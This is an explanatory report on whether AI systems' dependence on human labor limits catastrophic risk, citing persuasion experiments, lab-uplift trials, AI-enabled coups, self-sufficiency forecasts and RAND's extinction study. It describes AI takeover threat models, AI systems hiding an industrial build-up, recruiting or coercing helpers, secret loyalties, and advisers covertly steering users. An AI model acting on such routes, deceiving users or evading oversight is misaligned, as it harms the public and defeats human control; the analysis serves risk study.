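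None of these cases involved serious harm, but they show that an agent can find a person, agree on a task and get it done, and that the person may not know or may not mind that the client is software. Relying on workers to refuse or report harmful jobs fails when an errand looks innocent. It works much better for jobs that are obviously criminal, and for work that takes months of skilled effort, because people who do such work usually want to know what it is for. Paying strangers would therefore help an attacker most with small physical steps in a mostly digital plan, such as carrying a device into a building whose computers are not connected to the internet.

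### How well AI persuades

The best evidence on whether AI can persuade people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters could choose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research.

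| Who did the persuading | Average shift, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI that beat them | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | About 13 points |

The AI systems were more persuasive than the debaters mainly because they wrote more. Their replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed an AI system down and limited it to messages of human length, it was only about as persuasive as the coached debaters. Persuasion rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

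In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. They increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI system increased it by about 21 pence.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI systems' effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants from the fourth experiment made a new decision about donating, neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect.

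Everyone in those experiments had agreed to sit through a conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when the persuader has to wait for an opening. It randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One used a chatbot that secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit and listen.

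Evidence from outside the laboratory also mostly suggests that AI persuasion has limited effects. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and the Republicans then did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weak evidence on its own, since many other things influenced voters. Tadepalli also cites a campaign that used chatbots to text voters, in which only 1.7% of the people contacted replied. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve.

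An AI system that tried to win power by changing a country's mind would therefore run into a strong brake, which is people's indifference. Recruiting a few helpers is a different problem, because the average person doesn't matter. According to Tadepalli, between 10 and 20% of the voters who answered the chatbots stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Out of a million people contacted, that would be

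1,000,000 × 1.7% × 10 to 20% = 1,700 to 3,400 people

A few thousand attentive listeners would hardly affect a national election, but they could be enough for someone who needs to recruit ten accomplices. It also matters less that the effect fades if the helper acts the same day. But chatting about politics for an hour is very different from committing a crime, and each of the million people contacted is a possible witness. No ethics board would let researchers test whether AI can talk someone into a serious crime, so the experiments leave out the case that matters most.

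It is also harder to get people to act on advice than to agree with it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 people decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Neither advice from ChatGPT nor advice from another person changed how much they gave. AI did change behavior in the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, but that system had been told to raise money, and the stake was a pound. An AI system with a goal may be much more effective than one that only gives advice, but people may also be more careful with larger sums.

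Deceiving people looks easier than persuading them openly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people consult an AI adviser about everyday choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle criticism at work. Advisers with a hidden instruction to push a worse option raised the share of people who preferred one by up to 38 percentage points, and at least three quarters of the people they misled still called them helpful. People can't report a manipulator they haven't noticed, so the safeguard skeptics point to offers little protection here. The choices were minor, though,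 and most people would check more carefully before doing something dangerous.

The companies that build the models can also reduce this risk. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models told to argue for or against conspiracy theories substantially changed people's belief in both directions. Telling the models to use only accurate information greatly weakened their arguments for the theories, and one model almost always refused to make them. A later correction also reversed the increase in belief. These protections don't help if the person running the model removes them, or if the AI system itself has the hidden aim.

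### Biological weapons and laboratory skill

A biological attack is the clearest example of a catastrophe that would require people to do physical work but might require very few of them. Someone has to plan it, obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the result. Planning takes mostly knowledge, while laboratory work takes mostly practical skill. The skeptics' strongest argument is that a chatbot can explain a laboratory technique but can't perform it.

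AI systems surpassed most specialists in knowledge some time ago. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own fields, according to METR (2026). The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an experiment in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet.

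Tests in real laboratories are rarer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two small ones from 2025. Anthropic's test had eight participants and found no sign that AI helped. In the other, which had ten participants, the AI group did somewhat better, but the sample was too small for the difference to mean much.

The largest study is Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly chose 77 to use the leading AI models, with the usual safety filters switched off, and gave the other 76 only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the work. The tasks included growing human cells, assembling DNA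 and producing a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy. Together, they resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

| Result | With AI | Internet only | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | AI group between 0.24 and 2.62 times as likely to succeed |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | Just short of statistical significance |
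| Estimated success on a typical task | 1.4 times as high | – | Between 0.74 and 2.62 times |

AI made no detectable difference to the main result, though it did help people get further. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. But both groups named YouTube as their most useful source.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. They can say more confidently that AI did not make success on a typical task much more than 2.6 times as likely. The trial also did not require anyone to find materials, set up a laboratory, or join the tasks into one project, all of which a real attacker would have to do.

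About 94% of the novices failed, but a lack of practical skill seems to explain only part of this. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) draws on the participants' notebooks and conversations to examine the DNA task, which begins with a choice made entirely on a computer. In the original records, 56 of the 60 AI-group participants who requested materials had requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. Many had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 went into their final attempt with a plan that could work, and 12 of them (41%) completed the task.

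If all 60 had started with a sound plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who planned badly may also have been worse at lab work. But much of the failure came from bad advice, which is a problem of knowledge, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. Hands-on skill also seems to have mattered less than expected in growing cells. Experts had thought this step would be hard because it depends on feel and experience, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it.

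Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people lump very different abilities together as practical skill. A beginner can learn to handle basic equipment in days with a teacher or weeks without one, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has written about. They think the simplest kinds of misuse require only the basic skills. The trial partly supports their view at best, because eight weeks was too short for nearly all the participants. However, a good AI adviser might be able to help diagnose unfamiliar failures.

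Nobody yet knows how novices would do in the laboratory with the models of late 2026. In November, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a small trial in which novices only wrote plans, and said that the company's laboratory trials with more capable models were at an early stage. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would expect human-caused outbreaks to become twice as likely if a repeat of the wet lab trial found a bigger effect, with AI multiplying novices' success by five. This suggests that they see laboratory skill as one barrier among several. Doubling the illustrative yearly risk of 0.1% used earlier would raise the chance of a catastrophe over fifty years from about 5% to about 10%, though many outbreaks would never grow that large.

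Machines very different from household robots are also taking over some of the handwork. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn a written request into an experiment and run the instruments. People built, stocked and repaired the laboratory, and it worked only with DNA and related molecules, not living cells. But the person requesting an experiment there needs much less skill than before. A laboratory bench is far more predictable than a kitchen, so this kind of automation could spread while robots still struggle with housework.

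An attack that depends on people to do the physical work needs only one person or a small group who wants mass death. Such people are very rare, but they exist. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and it intended to kill large numbers of people. Its attempt to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 harmed nobody, largely because of its own technical failures, and its nerve-gas attack on the subway two years later killed more than a dozen people. Aum lacked competence far more than willingness, and a better adviser would weaken that barrier. Other barriers would remain, including suppliers who check orders, companies whose models refuse to help, and the police.

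### People who use AI to seize power

Of the routes to catastrophe, coups have historically been the most constrained by the need for willing people. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to obey, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991 a group of Soviet leaders tried to take power in Moscow and sent in troops, but commanders refused to attack the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days.

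Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this constraint. They describe three ways this might happen. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to him. The leader of an AI company could train systems with a secret loyalty that no inspection detects and that appears only later, for example in military robots. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use the systems' skill at hacking, strategy and weapons design to outmatch everyone else. The report proposes audits for hidden loyalties, rules against AI systems helping with a coup, and several independent suppliers for the systems a state depends on.

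A coup of this kind would count as a catastrophe if it involved mass killing, or if the new rulers came to depend on AI systems they could no longer correct. A dictatorship that kept its AI systems under control would be terrible, but people would still be in control.

Parts of the plan don't need robots. AI systems could read every officer's messages to find the disloyal ones, draft the decrees and keep the ministries running after the officials walk out. The plotters would then need the consent of fewer people, but they would still need some people to control the streets. A leader already in office has an advantage because soldiers tend to obey orders that look legal. An outsider, or an AI system acting for itself, would have to win over people with no duty to obey it, and the weak effects of mass persuasion suggest that this would be hard.

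Of the routes to catastrophe that depend on people, robots would play the largest role in a coup. Soldiers can refuse orders, and an army of machines that never refused would remove that last check, so anyone worried about coups has good reason to follow military robotics. However, the relevant machines would be armed drones and driverless vehicles, which do not need dexterous hands.

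## Whether AI systems could survive without people

People still do most of the work that keeps computers running, so AI systems that killed everyone before machines could do that work would soon stop running too. This is the best reason to treat capable robots as a milestone, because AI systems could not kill everyone and keep running without them. The argument is less reassuring if computers need only a few people, or if many terrible outcomes would leave those people alive.

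### Why killing everyone would also end the AI

AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* makes the argument in detail. TAI means transformative AI, which is AI powerful enough to change society drastically. The essay responds to a scenario from Yudkowsky in which humanity loses to a superior AI and everyone on Earth drops dead in the same second. It argues that the AI would not win either, because nobody would be left to run the power plants.

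Data centers get their electricity from a grid, whose power plants need staff and spare parts made by other people. The chips that run AI last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Each step depends on a few companies in different countries, and much of the knowledge is in their engineers' heads.

Suppose some AI systems could keep the power on but could not make chips. If each chip lasts six years and the chips are evenly spread in age, a sixth of the original chips would fail each year, leaving half after three years and none after six. Without people, the power would probably fail much sooner, since many plants need regular fuel deliveries and nobody would repair storm damage.

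AI Impacts argues that an AI trying to learn all these skills first could not be sure of them without practice, and that people would notice it running a chip factory much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. Enslaving or persuading the skilled workers would also be hard, because there are many of them, all over the world. An AI that did not care whether it survived would have less reason to kill everyone. The usual explanation for why an AI would do so is that it wants resources for some long-term goal, and it would have to survive long enough to use them.

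Readers of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* on the forum LessWrong raised two good objections. The first is that an AI able to kill everyone at once could also foresee that doing so might doom it, and would make itself independent of people first. It might find a simpler way to make computers, or keep some people alive for generations. In that case, its dependence on people would delay extinction but not prevent it.

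The second objection concerns an AI that lacks such foresight. One reader imagined a system that plays the part of a villain and seizes a large share of the world's computers and power without thinking through the consequences. It does enormous damage, and when it later needs a repair, no one is available to make it. The reader compared this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. LeCun says that today's agents can't predict the results of their own actions. If he is right, their need for power-plant workers won't reliably restrain them.

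### What self-sufficient AI has to be able to do

In January 2026 Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a clearer milestone than AGI, a term she thinks people have watered down. She defines it as a set of AI systems and the chips, power supply, factories and robots that support them, which could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

To avoid shutting down, the AI systems would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace power lines, cooling equipment and buildings. At first they could easily copy themselves by rewriting their software to fit more copies onto the same chips. Once they could fit no more, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centers and power stations. To continue for centuries, they would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran out, cope with heat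 and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves against geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Cotra thinks this would take science well beyond what people know now.

The milestone depends on what companies have installed as well as on what AI can do. An AI might be able to run a power station with robots, but if people still did that work by hand, there might be too few robots when the people died. Cotra considers this a strength of the definition. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to automate as fast as they can, and doubts that regulation or habit would hold the AI industry back by more than a couple of years. She also expects a period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain and nobody can tell whether the AI systems could manage without them.

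An AI system willing to gamble could act before it reached this standard. Growing indefinitely is much harder than lasting ten years on stored chips and solar panels while a few thousand robots build more robots. One of the LessWrong readers similarly argued that an AI with enough automated industry might have years to learn how to repair and expand it. Cotra's milestone is therefore a cautious estimate of when an AI could be sure of surviving.

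### Ten years or fifty

In their 2026 debate, Cotra and Lee gave very different forecasts for the same milestone.

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | More likely than not | – |
| Within 20 years | – | Less than 10% |
| Median | Less than 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | – | 10 to 20% |

In her January essay, Cotra also thought five years was possible. Lee said 20 years was the earliest that sounded plausible to him. Years of reporting on robots and self-driving cars have given him a strong intuition that anything in the physical world takes longer than people expect.

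Cotra's forecast assumes that companies will automate physical and office work at the same time, and that AI will become much more intelligent in general. She compares physical work with mental work, where programmers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time with special methods, but models later learned coding, conversation and essay writing together when companies trained them on a very broad mixture of text. She expects companies to automate mining, construction and maintenance together in a similar way.

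Lee thinks that once somebody builds a humanoid with all the abilities it needs, it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap robots. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades.

Cotra asked whether, if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and production doubled every year, it would be right to extend the trend. Lee agreed that manufacturing becomes predictable once it has begun to grow. Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026, or about 50,000 a year. If production doubled every year from there, the total built by the end of the kth year would be

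50,000 × (2^k − 1)

That passes 10 million in the eighth year, 2033, and 100 million in the eleventh, 2036. So a steady doubling is fast enough for Cotra's forecast, provided the robots are useful and don't wear out.

Lee's main doubt is about how quickly robots wear out. If each robot lasts only a week, keeping N robots at work takes 52 × N new ones a year. A workforce of 1,000 would use up 52,000 robots a year, about as many as the world now makes. A workforce of 10 million would use up 520 million, more than five times the number of motor vehicles the world builds each year. If each robot lasted five years, the same 10 million would need only 2 million replacements a year. Durability therefore matters at least as much as production growth, and it is harder to forecast.

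Lee also expects companies to leave the last part of most jobs to people for a long time. A machine bolted to the floor is cheaper and sturdier than a humanoid and can do nearly all of a task if somebody brings it the parts. He thinks companies would automate 95 to 99% of the work, hire people for the rest and expand production enormously, but always depend on people. He would change his mind if cheap, reliable humanoids began to spread quickly, even with poor hands, because engineers could redesign machines to have bigger knobs. Cotra would move her forecast later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, or if the automated share of the work of making chips and power stopped growing.

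These forecasts are the judgments of two well-informed people, and neither comes from a model that anyone could check. But giving them equal weight implies at least a 25% chance of self-sufficient AI within ten years, because half of Cotra's probability is already 25%. That is too high to safely assume the milestone is far off.

### Know-how in chip factories

Cotra and Lee also disagreed about whether AI systems would know enough to run the factories. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Thousands of people in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, know things such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault, and nobody has written much of this down.

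Cotra gave two replies. The first is that companies may train AI systems on this kind of knowledge, because automating a Taiwanese technician's job would be profitable. The second is that AI systems may become so good at learning that they can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The second reply carries the risk that AI Impacts described, because AI systems that planned to learn after everyone had died would not survive if the equipment failed before they had learned enough.

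Lee doubted that automation would be as profitable as Cotra expects. A factory with fewer workers would save on salaries, but it would not necessarily produce chips faster, and he suspects that chip makers have already automated most of the routine work and keep the remaining workers for when something breaks. Cotra answered that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. If AI systems could do the work, companies could build new factories in places that lack trained workers.

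Collier, the debate's moderator, pointed out that chip making depends on thousands of suppliers, some in small industries that nobody has much incentive to automate. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots would do those jobs without special training for each one. Her forecast therefore depends heavily on robots that can handle unfamiliar work, which has so far been hardest for robots.

### How many people the machines need

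Full independence from people is an extreme requirement, and Cotra thinks weaker milestones may be more useful to governments. She asked Lee about an AI population that needed only a thousand unskilled people. They would wear cameras and earpieces and do manual work on instructions from the AI systems, which would have the expertise.

Lee agreed that something like this could come a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he thought it would take tens of millions of people. Cotra said she was imagining millions of robots, with people doing only what the robots couldn't. Lee still thought thousands of people would be too few, because the jobs are too scattered for a single town of helpers to do them all. People would have to climb telephone poles, fell trees and crawl under buildings to connect cables. If a factory needed a mineral from a mine in Chile, someone would have to be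 at that mine to do what its machines couldn't. When pressed, Lee said he didn't know whether the number was in the millions, the tens of millions or the hundreds of millions.

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep running. She wants researchers to map every step of chip making and power generation, record who or what does it, and track how the number of people needed falls. Nobody has yet made such a map, so her figure is little more than an informed guess.

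The fewer workers AI systems need, the less protection people get from being needed. As long as AI systems need tens of millions of workers in many countries, they can't bribe or threaten them all without the rest of the world noticing. If they need only a few thousand, Cotra points out, a small group who were coerced or willing to change sides could be enough. The protection would therefore weaken as automation spread, and much of it could be gone before anyone announced that AI was self-sufficient.

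Even today's number is a small fraction of humanity, since fifty million people would be about 0.6% of the world's 8.2 billion. Those workers also need farmers, doctors and builders, so the total is higher, but an economy that existed only to support data centers could be far smaller than today's.

### People working on an AI system's instructions

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how growth in physical production might speed up in three stages. In the first, which Davidson and Hadshar expect to be long, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots run the factories and build more robots. In the third, very small machines do the building.

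The first stage requires no progress in robotics. Workers carry phones or other sensors, an AI watches what they do and advises each of them as they work, and it also plans whole factories and coordinates large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how much more the world could produce this way by combining three gains:

| Source of the gain | Increase |
|---|---|
| Ordinary workers perform about as well as the best ones | about 2 times |
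| Ordinary firms run about as well as the best ones | about 3 times |
| Office workers whose jobs AI has taken move to manual work | about 2 times |

These multiply to 12, which they round to about 10. They call the work a rough research note and say they are less confident in it than usual. The estimate for firms is probably the weakest of the three, because some firms outperform others thanks to better equipment, which advice can't supply. They chose a smaller gain to try to allow for this. But even a twofold increase would be a huge change, and companies could begin without waiting for new machines.

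This stage makes AI more dependent on people's physical labor and people more dependent on AI's decisions. If the AI systems that plan a country's factories began to act against its citizens' wishes, the workers could take out their earpieces, but they might no longer know how to run the factories without the AI. Each worker would also see only a small part of what the systems were doing. Lee hopes people would refuse to live this way. They would probably accept it more readily if it arrived gradually, as good advice that raised their pay.

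In the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar imagine a large set of factories that make the parts for machines that make more parts. Together the factories can reproduce everything in the set, so no single robot has to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that, with plenty of AI labor but today's physical technology, such factories could double the number of robots in about a year. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

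Growth would then accelerate, since producers usually become more efficient as they produce more. If robot technology improved like the economy as a whole, the growth rate would double after every three doublings in the number of robots. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months:

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 5.25 years for nine doublings, or 512 times as many robots

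That is much faster than Lee's 10 to 20 years. But the calculation starts when robots can already do every job in the chain, and Lee doubts this will happen soon. Davidson and MacAskill argue in *When will AI transform the physical world?* that the case for a process that speeds itself up is stronger in physical industry than in software.

Davidson and Hadshar expect all this to begin after AI has greatly accelerated its own improvement, so robots would follow AI's most important gains in reasoning. There is more data on mental work than on physical work, and computers can do mental work without new equipment. Once a company has trained a powerful AI system, it can run millions of copies at once, whereas making millions of humanoids would take years even with a perfect design. Davidson and Hadshar also give skeptics some support, because they think many routes to takeover depend on AI systems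 controlling new factories and machines, so a slower industrial expansion would delay those routes.

### Self-copying machines that are not robots

AI might also become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Cotra thinks very intelligent systems might direct people and robots in laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In her January essay she suggested that AI systems might eventually run inside microscopic machines that resemble bacteria and multiply within hours, using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. She thinks a very low probability for this path would be hard to justify. If AI became self-sufficient this way, a forecaster who counted only robots would miss it.

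Living things show that self-replicating machines are physically possible. Davidson and Hadshar note that some bacteria double in hours, and that fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days under ideal conditions. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe trees as factories that copy themselves and make wood out of air. They guess that a superintelligent AI might need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new organisms.

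The best answer to this guess is in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Lee's review of the book in his newsletter, Understanding AI. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can't control an AI system because they grow it through training instead of designing it piece by piece, so its behavior surprises them. Lee replies that organisms are grown too. If nobody, however clever, can predict a trained network in detail, an AI probably can't predict a new organism in detail either. It would have to run experiments, which are slow and often fail.

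Lee's reply is a good reason to doubt that the work would take a week, but it doesn't show that it would take fifty years, because an AI could run many experiments in parallel and learn more from each. In the debate he accepted that enough intelligent AI would probably find some way, though he thought it might take decades and a new kind of technology. He said engineers can build airplanes that outperform birds in many ways, but can't build anything with both a bird's efficiency and its ability to land on a branch. Nobody has demonstrated a general-purpose machine of the kind Cotra describes, so this path is much more theoretical than the robot path.

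### RAND's study of extinction

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician. They tried to disprove their starting hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they considered only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

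They found no plausible way to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Detonating all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads would be catastrophic, but it would probably throw up less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and it could not irradiate all usable farmland.

RAND found extinction by disease harder to dismiss, and did not rule it out, but could not say whether it was likely. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. A combination of pathogens might come closer to killing everyone, but isolated communities would shut themselves off, and the AI would have to reach them too.

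The third method was to heat the planet with industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. RAND considered this a true extinction threat but found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* reproduces the four requirements that the study arrived at. An AI would need:

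1. The objective of causing human extinction.
2. The ability to work with key physical systems that computers control.
3. A way to keep running after the people who maintain it were gone.
4. Enough skill at persuasion or deception to get people's help and stay unnoticed.

Vermeer concludes that an AI without all four would fail. The third is the skeptics' argument about power plants, and RAND's strongest case for it involves disease. If a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down," and the AI would stop working before it could find the survivors.

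The requirement that an AI be able to survive without people fits the gas scenario less well. The gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so they could keep heating the planet after the last data center had stopped. The Sociable's summary of what an AI would need in that scenario includes large-scale chemical manufacturing, concealment and the objective of ending humanity, but not survival without maintainers. An AI that wanted to outlive humanity would avoid such a plan, but one that wanted only to end humanity, or that served a person who did, might still pursue it.

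The study is more careful than its reassuring tone suggests. RAND acknowledges that an attacker could combine methods, for example by aiming nuclear weapons at population centers that a pandemic had spared. Vermeer says it is plausible that somebody could build an AI with all four abilities, perhaps by accident. He opposes shutting down AI development, because people value its benefits, but supports AI safety research, fewer nuclear weapons and better disease monitoring.

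A reply published the following month objected that a system much more intelligent than its critics would not have to choose from their three methods. Its main complaint was that RAND had set the bar in the wrong place, because conquerors seldom kill everyone. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered:

1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013%

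By this argument, an AI could gain control after killing very few people, and could then cause extinction by any method it chose, without needing to act quickly.

The percentage makes the example look more useful than it is. The German army had already broken through the Dutch defenses when the bombers came, so the Dutch were surrendering to a force that could occupy their country. An AI system would need something equivalent, whether soldiers who obeyed it or control of things people could not do without. One reader of the reply also defended RAND for deliberately asking a narrow question. Vermeer had said plainly that a global catastrophe or a collapse of society was "not enough for us."

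But the reply is right about the order of events. RAND's third requirement applies to an AI that kills people quickly while they still run the power plants. If an AI gained lasting control first, it could have people build the robots that would later replace them. Self-sufficiency would then come after the takeover, too late to serve as a warning.

### What being needed protects people from

AI systems that killed everyone could keep running only if they were already self-sufficient when the last person died. Most other catastrophes would not require self-sufficiency.

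| Outcome | Who would keep the computers running | Must AI be self-sufficient first? |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic that kills 100 million people | The survivors | No |
| Loss of control | Workers and companies that still depend on the systems | No |
| AI takeover | The people under AI rule | No |
| Extinction | Machines | Yes, unless the AI misjudges its needs or doesn't care about surviving |

A pandemic that killed 100 million people would kill about 1.2% of humanity. If it struck all occupations equally, nearly 99% of the people who run power plants and chip factories would survive. The World Health Organization estimates that Covid-19 caused almost 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, and data centers kept running throughout.

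A much deadlier pandemic would be different. Nobody knows how many deaths would make the power grid fail, but a society that lost half its people might not be able to keep it working. An AI system that cared about its future would therefore have reason to avoid some disasters well short of human extinction.

Robotics constrains takeover even less. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly rule the world, and keep firm control of it, while people still did essential physical work for them. Human rulers have always depended on farmers and soldiers. But a general strike in the power industry could threaten an AI ruler's existence, whereas few strikes threaten a human ruler's. Much would depend on whether the workers could organize without the AI finding out, and whether they were willing to lose the electricity that also ran their own hospitals and water pumps.

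Cotra herself warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before taking measures to keep AI systems under control. She finds the milestone useful because an AI system that attempted a takeover in the near future would probably try to depend less on people, and observers could watch for that. Building an independent industrial base in secret would be difficult. Lee wrote in a comment on Understanding AI that a large factory needs permits, that the local authorities would want to meet the chief executive, and that workers would report it if they realized they were building killer robots. A factory on a remote island would need ports and airports first, and governments would notice the deliveries. These obstacles would be much smaller if a government built the robot factories itself.

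A reader of the same newsletter proposed deliberately keeping AI systems dependent on people by banning robots dexterous enough to repair power lines and replace servers. Another suggested allowing repair robots if an on-site operator controlled them. The first reader replied that the rule would have to work worldwide, against people with strong financial reasons to break it, and that inspectors could see whether a robot had skilled hands more easily than whether it had a wireless connection. The first reader also admitted that a ban would have a very high economic cost. If the ban held, AI systems would still need people, which would protect humanity against extinction by an AI that wanted to survive, but it would not stop that AI from ruling the people it needed.

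## Human-level AI and narrower thresholds as milestones

Self-sufficient AI is a sensible milestone for human extinction caused by an AI system that is trying to survive, but most other catastrophes could happen long before AI is self-sufficient. Forecasters who want an earlier milestone usually choose human-level AI. Most published forecasts are about when that will arrive, but people who give very different dates often mean different things by "human-level AI".

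### Whether human-level AI includes manual work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." It doesn't mention bodies, so whether an AI without one could qualify depends on how one measures "most." The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. An AI system that did all of those jobs better than people, but no others, would fall short of half the work by either measure. Counting the planning and paperwork in manual jobs as well would probably bring the total past half, but if only whole jobs count, reaching AGI would require machines that can drive, lift or repair things.

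Other definitions leave out manual work on purpose. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, argues that physical skill makes a system more general but should not be required for AGI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo runs, asks when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks" (Kokotajlo 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

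Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI." His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It would have no body, but it could do anything a person can do with a screen, a keyboard and an internet connection, and could work alone for weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, which Amodei sums up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter."

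Amodei considers the lack of a body the best possible counterargument to his worry that such a system could take over the world. He replies that the system could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and speed up the development of better robots. He also doubts that physical presence is necessary, because people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. The last point is the strongest for now, since people can do far more kinds of physical work than any machine the system could take over.

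### How much the definition moves the date

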